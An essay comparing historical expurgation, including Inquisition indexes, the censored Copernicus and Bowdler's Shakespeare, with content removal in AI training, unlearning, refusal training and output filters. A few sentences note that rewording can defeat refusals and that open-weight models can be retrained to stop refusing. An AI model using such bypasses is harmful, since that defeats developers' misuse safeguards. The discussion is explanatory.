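# Historical expurgation and the removal of content from AI training data and outputs

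## What expurgation is and how content is removed from AI models

Expurgation is the removal or alteration of parts of a work so that the rest may circulate. Churches, governments, schools and publishers have expurgated books, encyclopedias and official files for centuries. Developers of AI language models now do something that looks similar when they remove unwanted material from the text a model learns from, from the finished model, or from its answers. Uncut copies of many expurgated works survive, so historians can check how the cuts changed the text and whether readers recovered the missing parts. The evidence on AI models is much newer and comes mostly from audits and experiments.

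*Expurgating the Classics* (Harrison and Stray, 2012), a collection of essays on editions of Greek and Latin authors, defines expurgation as "the deliberate removal (purging) of offensive matter from texts". Editors also reword offensive lines, move them to the back of the book or leave them in a language few readers know, and a useful definition has to cover these methods too.

Expurgation removes parts of a work and lets people read the rest, whereas a ban keeps the whole work from readers. The Catholic Church did both. EBSCO's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum* notes that people often confuse the Index of Prohibited Books, which listed forbidden works, with the Index Expurgatorius, which listed passages to delete before anyone could read the book. A banned book is plainly missing, but an expurgated one may look complete, so readers may take it for what the author wrote.

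Expurgation can happen without government involvement. Noel Perrin, who wrote a history of expurgated books in England and America, reserved the word "censorship" for what governments usually impose. He called bowdlerism, named after the Shakespeare editor Thomas Bowdler, "a voluntary act", according to the reading notes in Whiki's *Perrin 1969*. The law requires AI developers to remove some content, but many other removals are voluntary and follow company policy. In government archives, the usual form of expurgation is redaction, which means hiding parts of a document before its release.

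### Four operations

A cut is visible if it leaves a mark or gap that readers can see. When a book owner in Counter-Reformation Italy glued blank paper over a forbidden passage, for example, readers could tell that something was underneath.

A silent cut leaves no such sign. The 1913 Loeb edition of the Roman poet Catullus came close to one when it presented a shortened poem 16 as a "fragment", an example that the review of *Expurgating the Classics* singles out. Readers could see that the poem was incomplete, but the label suggested that the missing lines had been lost through damage to the manuscripts, when in fact the editor had removed them. Visibility is therefore a matter of degree, since an edition can show that text is missing but hide the reason.

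Substitution replaces the removed words with others. Catullus addressed poem 48 to a young man, Juventius, and an expurgated version changed the name *Iuventi* to *puella*, "girl".

The last operation leaves the text whole but restricts who may read it. Early Loeb volumes printed some obscene passages in a language other than English, which in practice reserved them for classically educated men. The Church similarly gave some scholars written permission to read forbidden books.

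### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. The weights hold no knowledge before training, and everything the model learns comes from adjusting them.

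Training adjusts the weights by having the model predict text. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text contains "Water boils at 100 degrees". The software feeds in "Water boils at", and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If the model gave the actual next token probability *p*, the error, or loss, is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. An algorithm then calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly in those directions. After a very large number of these steps, the model can continue texts that were not in its training data, because its weights reflect regularities of grammar, fact and style.

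Developers call this stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. During post-training, developers refine the base model using chosen examples and ratings of its answers. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, other software and safety checks.

The training corpus is the body of text used in pre-training. *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Held, traces its growth. BERT, a 2018 model, learned from about 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and books, which its developers considered good enough to use without filtering. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that later developers used as raw material, holds around 100 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much, so programs have to do nearly all of the selecting.

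Training also mixes the influence of many texts together, so a passage can't be removed from a model the way an editor cuts a line from a poem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a paper on law and AI policy, points out that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one training example in a model's weights, as one would delete an entry from a database. Some passages survive in a model almost word for word, but most leave only a diffuse influence.

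### Where developers remove content

The earliest way to remove content is data filtering, which takes documents or passages out of the corpus before the model learns from them. Held sorts the common filters into three types. The first applies written rules, the simplest of which is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word. The second uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a small language model trained on approved prose such as Wikipedia, and discards text that scores too high. The third uses a classifier, a program that developers train on labelled examples of wanted and unwanted text. It scores how likely each text in the corpus is to belong to a category, and developers drop every text on the wrong side of a threshold.

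Many of these filters remove spam and gibberish, and the same tools are used to remove dangerous or offensive material. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, developers first audit the data, using classifiers to flag dangerous or offensive material that specialists such as biosecurity experts may help judge, and then choose what to exclude. This choice is difficult because a model that has seen misinformation in training might be better at recognising it, and the same facts about viruses can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Exclusion also may not work, because a model might piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless scientific papers.

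Developers can try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model through further training, which is called unlearning. Demand for it came partly from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked how a company could honour such a request without discarding the whole model. The most thorough method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch, but this is often too expensive.

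Another method, gradient ascent, needs less computation and reverses the usual training update. An ordinary training step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L, where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Gradient ascent instead uses θ + η∇L, computed on the unwanted text, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. Because the model uses the same weights for other subjects, this may also damage harmless knowledge.

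Much of what is called unlearning aims only to suppress knowledge, not remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods intended to remove knowledge by changing the weights from methods intended to suppress it, which can act on the user's question, the model's internal calculations or the scores that decide its next word. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* makes the same distinction and adds that achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other. Suppressed content may still be in the weights, and a model retrained without certain documents may still produce the unwanted content by generalising from the documents that remain.

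Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without trying to remove the underlying knowledge. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the highly rated ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, present this as a way to make models resist misuse even when they have dangerous knowledge. To make refusals harder to bypass, developers also invent attacks, such as disguised requests, and train the model to refuse those too.

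An output filter blocks or rewrites a model's answer before or while the user sees it. It is usually a separate classifier and leaves the model itself unchanged. A similar check can stop a dangerous question before it reaches the model. These filters work only while the developer controls the system. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are published so that anyone can run and retrain it, users can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Companies therefore also decide who gets which kind of access. Some models are available only through a company's own application, while others can be downloaded by anyone.

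Developers combine these measures, hoping that one will work where another fails. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists filtering, refusal training and phased access among the safety measures that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain throughout a model's life.

### How far the old and new operations might correspond

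Each of these measures has a plausible counterpart among the historical operations, but there is a reason each comparison might not hold.

| Measure | Nearest historical operation | Reason for the likeness | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Silent cut | Nothing in the remaining text marks the gap | A model combines many documents and may rebuild the missing content |
| Unlearning | Substitution | The altered model still gives some answer where the old one stood | No editor chose the new words, and the change may spread to other subjects |
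| Refusal training | Visible cut | The user sees that the model has declined | Rewording the question may bring the content back, while ink covers the same words for every reader |
| Output filter | Visible cut if it blocks, substitution if it rewrites | The user gets a notice or different words | The filter judges each new answer, so there is no fixed original for comparison |
| Limits on access | Restricting who may read | The content stays whole for approved users | Anyone who obtains the weights can also alter the model |

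These pairings are hypotheses. They would be better supported if expurgated books and AI models showed the same kinds of damage and the same routes of recovery. The first pairing would be of little use as a guide if silent cuts in books misled readers for generations while models trained on filtered text reconstructed the missing facts.

A filter that drops an entire web page bans that page but expurgates the corpus, because the rest of the corpus is still used to train the model. Historical findings about banned books may therefore fit some filters better than findings about cut passages.

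### Precision and recall

A program or person selecting material for removal can remove the wrong items or miss real targets. Precision measures the first kind of mistake and is the share of removed items that were real targets. Recall measures the second and is the share of real targets that were removed.

A corpus of 1,000,000 documents might contain 10,000 targets for removal. A filter that catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other documents would remove 9,500 targets and miss 500. It would also remove 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless documents. Its recall would be 95%, but its precision would be about 16%, because only 9,500 of the 59,000 removed documents would be targets.

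Precision is low because the targets are rare. If 100,000 of the million documents had been targets, the same filter would have removed 95,000 of them along with 45,000 harmless documents, for a precision of about 68%. To reach 90% precision in the original case without letting more targets through, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless document in 940, instead of one in 20.

Developers can trade one measure against the other by moving the classifier's threshold. A stricter setting catches more targets but also removes more harmless text. Neither measure accounts for which documents the filter gets wrong. The 49,500 harmless documents are unlikely to be a random sample, because a filter errs most often on text that resembles its targets. A filter for weapons biology, for example, will tend to remove ordinary virology too. The 500 remaining targets may be nearly worthless,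 or they may contain all of the unwanted knowledge if a single good document is enough to teach it.

### The two questions and the evidence for them

Two questions apply to every removal, old or new: how did it affect the text or knowledge that remained, and did anyone recover the removed content? Collateral loss is harmless material or a useful ability removed along with the target. People can recover removed content from another copy, from traces left behind, or by inference from what remains.

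For books, the firmest evidence comes from collation, the word-by-word comparison of two versions to find every difference. Collation shows exactly what an editor changed, but not how readers responded to the result. Printed lists of required cuts record what the authorities wanted removed, and historians can check surviving copies to see how far owners obeyed. When a government agency releases a page it had earlier redacted, historians can compare the hidden words with what outsiders had guessed, but only for the files that agencies eventually choose to open.

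Statistical studies examine what happened to authors, printers or whole cities under censorship. They can detect effects that comparing copies of a text would not show, such as books that were never written. However, it is hard to separate the effects of censorship from those of the wars, migrations and economic changes that often came with it.

Auditors can count what a filter removed from a training corpus and look for patterns in it, but an audit alone cannot establish what the model failed to learn as a result. To find that out, researchers train models that differ only in whether the content was removed and test them on the same questions, which historians of censorship have never been able to do with societies. The models in these experiments are often much smaller than the ones the public uses, so the results may not carry over. When researchers try to get removed content back out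 of a model, a success proves that the content was recoverable, but a failure shows only that those particular methods did not recover it.

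## Surviving copies and printed lists of cuts

Libraries still hold thousands of books that Catholic owners altered to comply with printed lists of cuts, but the first indexes of prohibited books contained no such lists. The University of Paris published a formal index in 1544, and for some decades most indexes named only the authors and titles that Catholics could not read. The University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents* describes how officials in Spain came to need a category between books they banned outright and books that could circulate freely. They assigned the work to Benito Arias Montano, a respected scholar, whose first expurgatory index appeared in Antwerp in 1571. The Spanish Inquisition then published a much larger pair, an index of banned books in 1583 and an index of books to expurgate in 1584. The second volume was more than twice as long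 as the first.

A list of cuts was longer than a list of banned books because a censor can ban a book in one line but needs a separate entry for every passage to correct. Spain's index had 72 pages in 1559, about 300 in the double edition of 1583–84 and more than a thousand by 1632. Local inquisitors probably did not leaf through volumes of that size each time they inspected a bookshop or a ship's cargo. New books also appeared faster than the compilers could list them, and some inquisitors wrote additions into their own copies by hand.

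Rome printed far fewer corrections. *The censorship of the Church of Rome* (Putnam, 1906), an old survey that relies heavily on earlier German scholarship, counts only one expurgatory index in the papal series, from 1607. More often the Roman authorities suspended a book *donec corrigatur*, "until corrected", and left others to work out the corrections. A 1596 instruction made bishops and local inquisitors responsible for expurgating books already in print. They, along with booksellers and owners, altered the copies with pens, blades, paper and glue.

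### Medical books and reading licences

Medical books were hard to censor because doctors needed them. The papal index of 1559 banned the works of the Protestants Leonhart Fuchs, who wrote on plants and on the ancient physician Galen, and Conrad Gesner, who wrote a large history of animals. Yet medical writing contained little that the Church considered heretical in itself, as Martin (2021) points out in a review of Hannah Marcus's book *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020). Marcus, a historian of science, studied how Italian censors and physicians dealt with this problem.

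Marcus draws part of her evidence from archives and part from the altered books themselves, which are scattered across libraries in Europe and the United States. She treats these copies as a single archive and compares what owners did to hundreds of them. Comparing so many copies can show which alterations were routine and which may reflect one owner's habits.

Expurgated copies are hard to find because library catalogues rarely describe them as such. A cataloguer who doesn't recognise a censor's work may record "ink damage" where someone blacked out a passage. Dealers often tried to soak off pasted slips of paper before selling a book, and catalogues record the resulting marks as water stains. A note that two leaves are missing near the front may mean that an owner removed a dedication by a Protestant author. Marcus checks such gaps against the expurgatory indexes to see whether a censor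 had called for those pages to be removed.

Some of the alterations Marcus found are easy to miss. In a copy of Gesner's history of animals now at Stanford, an owner added pen strokes to the printed letters of the author's name, turning it into nonsense characters. Someone did the same to Fuchs's name in a book now in New York, and Marcus has found other examples in Genoa, Padua, Rome and the Vatican. Other owners covered text with gesso (a white plaster), glued pages together or cut leaves out. Some copies of a commentary on Ptolemy by the physician and astrologer Girolamo Cardano lack the leaves with his horoscope of Jesus.

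The owner of the Stanford Gesner also declared in a note at the front that Catholics could read the book without danger of anathema, citing the authority of Lelio de' Medici, the inquisitor of Pisa from 1586 to 1603. In the same small handwriting, the owner struck out the names of Erasmus and Luther and marked places where Gesner's Bible quotations differed from the Catholic text, but did not target the zoology.

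In most of these books, censors removed the names of Protestant authors, translators and even printers, but physicians could often keep the remedies. Censors also cut some subject matter, including passages on magic, astrology, divination and sex, and attacks on the clergy.

The Church struggled to recruit experts to choose the passages to cut. Its first attempt, at Padua, where many of Italy's leading medical scholars taught, largely failed because owners refused to hand over their books and few of the scholars finished the tedious reading. Later attempts went better. Girolamo Rossi, a physician from Ravenna, marked up so many books for the censors that he began to expurgate his own manuscripts in the same way. Martin describes a generation of scholars who learned to look for suspect statements as they read. Comparing printed editions could not reveal this change in habits, and measuring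 its wider effect on what people wrote requires statistical studies.

Physicians could also apply for a licence to read a prohibited book, mainly by arguing that it was useful to medicine. The Church granted many of these licences, mostly to powerful people and professionals in good standing, much as some AI developers now limit their most capable models to approved users. Applicants often asked for works by Paracelsus, a Swiss physician whose attacks on the clergy and interest in magic made him suspect, and even more often for works by Cardano. Requests for Fuchs's botanical works continued well into the seventeenth century.

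Many Italian doctors read these authors openly and with permission under the licences, so blacked-out pages alone don't show that doctors lost access to them. The licence records contain much less about students, apothecaries and other readers without the standing to apply, for whom an expurgated copy may have been the only lawful one.

### The census of Copernicus

Marcus's copies show how people expurgated books but not what share of owners obeyed. The best evidence on that comes from Nicolaus Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* (1543), a work of astronomy that placed the sun near the centre of the planets' orbits and made the earth one of the planets. The Congregation of the Index, the Roman office responsible for forbidden books, suspended the book in March 1616 pending correction. In 1620 the Congregation took the rare step of printing the exact corrections, so anyone with a copy can check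 whether an owner made them.

An internal report on the planned corrections to *De revolutionibus* survives. *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (Gingerich, 1981) tentatively attributes it to Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani. Its writer argued that the Church needed the book's observations to keep the calendar, and that removing the earth's motion altogether would destroy Copernicus's system instead of correcting it. As a middle way, he recommended rewriting the assertions about the earth's motion as hypotheses.

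The Vatican Observatory has published the 1620 list in English. It contains ten or eleven changes, depending on whether two small ones on the same page count separately.

| Place in the book | Required change |
|---|---|
| Preface | Cut most of the opening of the last paragraph |
| Book 1, chapter 1 | Add that it is immaterial whether the earth is at the centre, provided that the theory accounts for what observers see |
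| Book 1, chapter 8 | Reword two passages that argue for the earth's motion and cut the end of the chapter |
| Book 1, chapter 9 | Begin with "If, then, I assume that the earth moves" |
| Book 1, chapter 10 | Say that astronomers need not be ashamed to "assume" the motion, remove the word "correctly" from a later sentence, and cut the closing praise of the Almighty's work |
| Book 1, chapter 11 | Change the title so that it refers to the "hypothesis" of the earth's triple motion |
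| Book 4, chapter 20 | Remove a phrase from the title that classes the earth as a star |

The Congregation considered cutting chapter 8 entirely but chose to reword it, to satisfy scholars and keep the book's order intact. Gingerich, who examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy, found only one, in Cremona, from which an owner had removed the whole chapter.

These changes left the astronomy almost untouched. More than 90% of the book is technical material on calculating the positions of the planets, according to a review of Gingerich's later work in the London Review of Books, and nearly all of the corrections fall outside it. An astronomer with a corrected copy could still do every calculation that Copernicus had done. But the corrections made the theory, which Copernicus had presented as a description of the world, read as a convenient assumption.

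Many astronomers had already read Copernicus's book as a set of hypotheses that need not be true. Andreas Osiander, the Lutheran clergyman who saw the book through the press, had added an unsigned preface saying that they need not be even probable. The corrections brought Copernicus's own words into line with that preface. Readers could at least see where a correction had been made by hand, since the new words sat beside or on top of the old ones. If a printer set the same changes in type, as the Congregation permitted, readers could have come away thinking that Copernicus never claimed his hypotheses were true.

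Gingerich, a Harvard astronomer and historian, spent about three decades looking for copies. His census lists 277 copies of the first edition and 324 of the second, published in 1566. By 1981 he had found corrections in 33 of about 400 copies then in Europe. He used ownership marks and other records to work out where most of the books had been in 1620, and concluded that owners had corrected about 60% of the copies in Italy and relatively few elsewhere. The press release on the completed census, which SpaceNews carried, includes the same 60% figure and the statement that virtually nobody outside Italy had touched their copies.

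Gingerich found no corrected copies in Spain or Portugal, which is surprising because the Spanish Inquisition had produced the most detailed expurgatory indexes in Europe. A copy in Madrid that belonged to Juan de Pineda, the theologian who edited the Spanish index, helps explain why. Pineda had cut out the *Narratio prima*, an early account of Copernicus's theory by his pupil Rheticus that the 1566 edition reprinted, because the Spanish index prohibited it. He left Copernicus's own text alone, and the Spanish index specified no changes to it. Pineda almost certainly knew of the Roman order, so he seems to have disregarded it and followed the Spanish index.

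Gingerich also found little correction in France, even though many French copies were in Jesuit libraries, and suggested that the Jesuits regarded the Index as mainly a concern of the Dominicans, a rival order. A copy in Poznań, Poland, is evidence against applying that explanation to all Jesuits. Tomczak, in *Censored Copernicus*, reports that it belonged to a Jesuit college and has every correction on the list, with a note on the title page saying the book is permitted for that reason. One copy cannot establish what Jesuits generally did, but it does show that obedience depended on more than distance from Rome.

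Even in Italy, an owner could obey the order without hiding much. Some covered the words with heavy ink or pasted paper. Others drew a single line through them. Galileo did this in his own copy, with strokes so thin that the text stayed legible. Tomczak calls this "simulated censorship". In a copy at the Lincei Academy in Rome, the corrections almost draw attention to the original wording. The 60% is therefore the share of copies that bear the required marks. The share of Italian copies with the original words made illegible must have been lower, though Gingerich gives no figure for it.

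### What the lost copies could change

Counts like these cover only surviving books. The 601 copies in the census are about half of those originally printed, and the missing copies may have differed from them.

A rough calculation shows how much lost copies could affect the estimated correction rate. Gingerich had found 33 corrected copies by 1981. If nearly all of them were in Italy in 1620, and they made up 60% of the Italian copies he knew of, then he knew of about 55 Italian copies. Suppose that another 55 were in Italy in 1620 and have since disappeared. The true correction rate would have been 30% if owners had corrected none of the lost copies, and 80% if they had corrected all of them.

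Surviving copies could overstate or understate how often owners obeyed. Owners who feared the Inquisition might have destroyed uncorrected copies and kept corrected ones, which were safe to own, and this would make obedience look more common than it was. But later collectors may have valued clean copies and discarded defaced ones, and dealers who washed off pasted slips would have made some corrected books look untouched. Gingerich thought *De revolutionibus* too imposing to throw away lightly and too technical to wear out from use, so its surviving copies are probably more representative than those of a cheap medical handbook.

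The contrast between Italy and the rest of Europe is much more reliable than the 60% figure. Differences in survival alone could explain the contrast only if corrected copies had disappeared almost everywhere outside Italy while many survived inside it, and nobody has suggested why that would happen.

In the conference paper *The book nobody should read*, Bruni (2023) set out to follow up the census by surveying the copies now in Rome, where the Congregation sat, for signs of who owned and read them. The published abstract gives no counts, so it can't be used to check Gingerich's estimate. Palumbo, in *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still*, describes a *De revolutionibus* in Rome's Casanatense Library whose alterations match the 1620 list in full.

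### Lists of cuts as guides for readers

A censor who relies on thousands of owners to make the cuts has to tell them what to cut. The 1620 list gives the page, first words and last words of several condemned passages. Owners needed those details to find the right lines, but a curious reader with an uncorrected copy could also use them to find the passages that Rome considered most dangerous. Readers whose copies had already been cut could use the list to find the missing passages in someone else's uncut copy.

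Protestant printers found the Catholic lists of cuts useful and were reprinting them by the 1580s. In 1586 Jean Mareschal, a printer in exile in Heidelberg, pirated the 1571 Antwerp index. Lardner's *‘… through these words comes opinions into the world’* explains that Mareschal made the edition for Protestant readers, dedicated it to a Protestant prince and left out the place of printing so that suspicion would fall on Lyon. In 1601 Thomas Portau of Saumur, in France, reprinted the Spanish expurgatory index of 1584 with an introductory essay pointing out passages that the censors had condemned but the editor considered harmless. The Catholic authorities eventually banned such reprints of their own lists.

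Portau's editor used the list as evidence against the people who wrote it. He could make his argument without recovering any of the cut passages, because the entries showed what the Inquisition had objected to. An AI developer that filters its own training corpus has no comparable need to publish what it removes, so outsiders may have much less evidence to work with.

Thomas James, the first keeper of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, made the best-known index of this kind. The university confirmed his office in 1602, according to *Athenæ Oxonienses*, a collection of lives of Oxford writers. In 1627 he published *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis*, a general index of the books that Catholics prohibited. He stated in the title that the index was for the use of the Bodleian and that he had designed it specially for the library's curators. He did not say there that they should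 buy everything on it, so the title supports only part of the usual story that he intended the index as a shopping list for the library.

According to its title, the list also includes editions that Catholics had expurgated or meant to expurgate, which suggests a second use. A curator could use the list to avoid buying an edition with missing passages, or to work out which passages to check in a copy the library already owned. The Grub Street Project's *Publications of Thomas James* includes an earlier petition, from about 1607, in which James called for the reform of the works of the Church Fathers, the early Christian theologians, because he believed that Catholics had corrupted their texts. He therefore had reason to want a record of altered editions, whether or not he wanted to collect forbidden books.

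Other collectors may have taken the indexes as recommendations. Lardner raises this possibility for the Church of Ireland archbishops who built the Bolton Library, citing a work by the French political writer Jean Bodin that Archbishop William King acquired although it was on the Index. But a learned Protestant might have bought Bodin anyway, and owning a prohibited book does not show why the owner chose it.

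Editors of school texts could create the same kind of guide by accident. One edition of the Roman poet Martial printed the obscene epigrams together at the end instead of among the other poems. Byron mocked it in the first canto of *Don Juan* (1819). The young hero studies from expurgated classics whose editors, reluctant to mutilate the poet, put all the grosser parts in an appendix, "Which saves, in fact, the trouble of an index". Byron added a note saying that the edition of Martial was real.

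## Expurgated literature compared with the originals

An owner with a pen could alter only one copy of a book, but an editor could rewrite the text for every buyer of a new edition. Scholars can compare an expurgated edition with an uncut text to see which words the editor dropped, what replaced them and whether the cuts left visible gaps. With several editions, they can also work out when a change first appeared and which later printers copied it.

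Some differences between expurgated texts and their originals have nothing to do with censorship. When the Florentine grammarian Lionardo Salviati expurgated Boccaccio's *Decameron* in 1582, he also added punctuation, removed Latinisms and respelled words to match Florentine speech. *La lingua della rassettatura del Decameron di Lionardo Salviati* (Maino 2013) collates Salviati's full text with the four earlier versions he worked from, and concludes that he wanted to save as much of the book as he could and to repair wording that careless printers had damaged. A simple count of differences would include these repairs along with the censorship.

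The older text may also have gaps. In the early 1520s Daniel Bomberg, a Christian printer in Venice, completed the first full printed edition of the Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and discussion. It appeared before the Church began censoring the Talmud in print, so it is a natural choice to compare with later editions. But Langenegger (2023) notes in *Die frühneuzeitlichen Talmudausgaben im Bestand des Jüdischen Museums der Schweiz* that Bomberg left out a passage about the trial of Jesus. An earlier printer, Gershom Soncino, had already dropped Jesus's name from it. Anyone who compared only printed editions could miss such omissions, so scholars also need manuscripts.

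### Three rewritings of the *Decameron*

Giovanni Boccaccio's *Decameron*, written in the mid-fourteenth century, is a collection of a hundred stories that ten young people tell one another over ten days. Many of the stories make fun of priests, monks and nuns. The book was also the accepted model for Italian prose, so when the Church condemned it in 1559, Italian writers could no longer lawfully use the work they had learned to imitate. Rozzo, in *Sulla censura del Decameron a stampa fino all'"Indice" veneziano del 1549*, counts at least 51 editions from before the ban and puts the surviving share at about 1%. Censorship explains only part of that loss, because preachers such as Girolamo Savonarola had held public burnings in the fifteenth century.

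A group of Florentine scholars known as the Deputati prepared the first approved edition. In October 1571 their publisher received a letter with the Inquisition's terms. The book must contain nothing disparaging about priests, friars, abbesses or anything sacred, and the editors should change the names. A copy of the 1527 edition came with the letter, with every passage to remove marked in black ink and every passage to alter marked in red.

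*Un Decameron cinquecentesco* (Borgonovi, 2019) compares the Deputati's 1573 edition and Salviati's 1582 edition with a manuscript that Francesco Mannelli copied in 1384. The Deputati and Salviati had both used this manuscript, so they knew what they were changing.

The sixth story of the first day (1.6) shows how differently they worked. In Boccaccio's version, a rich but foolish man boasts after some wine that he has a vintage good enough for Christ to drink. A greedy friar and inquisitor pursues him for it, and the man outwits him with a clever remark. The Deputati cut the whole story and printed *Novella sesta manca*, "sixth story missing", in its place.

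The Inquisition found the 1573 edition too mild and banned it soon after publication, at great cost to the publishers. Salviati, commissioned to make a second attempt, had wide freedom to correct the book. He restored story 1.6 but replaced its villain, an inquisitor, with a captain of justice. In the heading, he changed the target of the attack from the hypocrisy of the clergy to the greed of judges. He also replaced the boast about Christ with unspecified "certain words" that, with some twisting, could seem disrespectful to the city government.

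Readers of the 1573 edition lost the story but knew it existed and could look for it in an older copy. Salviati's readers had a complete story with a satirical point that Boccaccio had not made. The title page also told them that Salviati had checked the book against old texts and restored its true reading. This was a fair description of much of the wording, if Maino is right, but it was badly misleading about the stories Salviati had rewritten.

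| Passage | Manuscript of 1384 | The Deputati, 1573 | Salviati, 1582 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, the sinner | A monk | A student | A young man |
| 1.6, the target | Hypocrisy of the clergy | Story missing | Greed of judges |
| 3.1, the women | Nuns | Poor young ladies | Women of a harem |
| 3.1, their superior | An abbess | A widowed countess | A woman |
| 3.1, whom the women must keep themselves for | God | A future husband | The Sultan |

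In story 3.1 a young man named Masetto pretends to be mute, gets work as a convent gardener and ends up sleeping with all the nuns. Salviati moved the story from Italy to near Alexandria, turning the convent into a harem and Masetto into Massèt, a young Jew. Salviati kept the change consistent, even in the line where one woman reminds another of their vow. He also moved story 9.2, about an abbess who puts on a priest's breeches by mistake, from Lombardy to the same harem.

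The literary historian Peter Brown, whom Borgonovi quotes, explained that Salviati moved the story abroad because pagans could set a bad example without offending readers, who expected them to behave badly. This explains the harem but not why the gardener had to be Jewish. Borgonovi thinks that Salviati meant to turn readers against Masetto by playing on contemporary hostility to Jews. Salviati may simply have wanted a character who was not a Christian, and comparing the texts cannot settle which it was. Boccaccio's story contained no Jew, and his Masetto was a likeable rogue. Salviati's version gave readers a Jewish deceiver and let them believe that Boccaccio had invented him. Unlearning methods that train a language model to replace names carry a similar risk, because a new name brings its own associations.

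Salviati changed some endings as well. In story 3.6, Boccaccio lets the adulterous lovers go on meeting happily, but Salviati has the woman die of guilt and the man die in a desert. In story 6.10, Boccaccio's Friar Cipolla cheats a crowd of villagers. Salviati turned him into an impostor dressed as a friar, added a note in the margin reminding readers of this, and brought in a bishop to unmask him and condemn him to death. But he kept Boccaccio's next sentence, in which the whole company finds the story a great pleasure, so the storytellers now seem to be laughing at an execution rather than a swindle.

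Luigi Groto, a blind playwright from Adria, near Venice, went much further than the Deputati and Salviati, who were scholars of the text. In his version, published in 1588, three years after his death, he treated each gap as a chance to invent a plot. Lazar (2014), in *Stilemi manieristici in un capolavoro trecentesco*, compares his inventions with what they replaced. In Boccaccio's first story, a wicked notary named Ciappelletto makes a false deathbed confession so convincing that people revere him as a saint. Groto dropped the confession. His Ciappelletto gets locked in a chest, thieves steal it, and people who mistake his screams for those of spirits put the chest on a fire and burn him alive.

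In story 1.3 Groto replaced Melchizedek, a Jew who escapes a sultan's trap by telling a parable in which three rings stand for the three religions. The new character is Polifilo, a young man who tells a tale of three rings to calm three women who have found out that he is the lover of all three. Another expurgator added a Jewish trickster to the *Decameron*. Judging by the Inquisition's instructions, which concerned the Church, neither change had to do with protecting or attacking Jews.

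Groto also replaced religious content with astrology in several stories, including 3.4, where a pious man became an amateur fortune-teller. This was an odd choice, since the Church was prosecuting fortune-telling at the time and had tried Groto in his youth for owning books by Erasmus and the occult writer Cornelius Agrippa.

Lazar found that even words Groto left unchanged could take on a new meaning. In story 1.4, Boccaccio says of a girl who gives in to an abbot that she was made neither of iron nor of diamond. Groto turned the abbot into an old father and added a second woman to tempt him, so the same remark now describes the old man's weakness. A collation that listed only altered words would miss this change.

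Printers reissued Salviati's edition nine times in about fifty years. *Rassettare il rassettato* (Pulsoni 2013) describes a copy of the 1582 edition in which someone, probably in the first half of the eighteenth century, wrote notes restoring Boccaccio's original text. The annotator needed another source to copy from, and many survived. Scholars today can use both Mannelli's manuscript and one in Boccaccio's own handwriting, so the original *Decameron* has been completely recovered.

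### The *Family Shakespeare*

Henrietta and Thomas Bowdler wanted people to read Shakespeare more. Henrietta published the first *Family Shakespeare*, containing twenty of the plays, anonymously in 1807. According to Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*, she aimed to remove whatever could offend "the religious and virtuous mind", so that the plays would suit children. Thomas, her brother and a doctor, put his name to a larger edition in 1818. He restored several scenes she had dropped but was stricter about sexual and religious allusions.

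The first edition of the Bowdlers' Shakespeare lacked about 10% of the original text, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bowdlers Wanted to Clean Up Shakespeare*. Much of the missing text was swearing and sexual humour. "God!" became "Heavens!" or disappeared. Other changes affected the plots. The edition cut a prostitute from *Henry IV, Part 2* and made Ophelia's death in *Hamlet* an accident. Shakespeare had left the cause of her death in doubt. The queen reports that a branch broke under Ophelia, but a priest and two gravediggers suspect suicide. Removing that doubt took only a small fraction of the cuts, so the share of text removed is a poor measure of the harm.

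The title page of the 1818 edition stated that the editor had omitted improper words and added nothing. Readers therefore knew that something was missing, but the edition had no notes showing where. The claim that nothing was added was untrue, as an example from *Othello* in the First Amendment Encyclopedia shows. Iago suspects that Othello has slept with his wife and says that "'twixt my sheets, he has done my office". Bowdler printed "in my bed, he has done me wrong", which keeps the accusation but adds words that Shakespeare did not write.

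Elsewhere in the play the loss was more serious. Iago wakes Desdemona's father at night to tell him that she has eloped, and describes the couple as animals mating. Bowdler cut the line about the ram and the ewe, and reduced another, about "the beast with two backs", to a report that the daughter and the Moor "are now together". The father gets the same information, but the audience no longer hears Iago use disgust to manipulate him. Iago later manipulates Othello in the same way, so the cuts weaken the main plot.

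Thomas Bowdler judged that *Othello* could not be made fit for family reading, and advised either reading parts of it aloud or moving it "from the parlour to the cabinet" for private study. *Measure for Measure* is about a judge who demands sex in return for a man's life, and an editor cannot remove that demand as easily as a crude joke in a comedy. Bowdler wrote that the play's beauties were "closely interwoven with its numerous defects".

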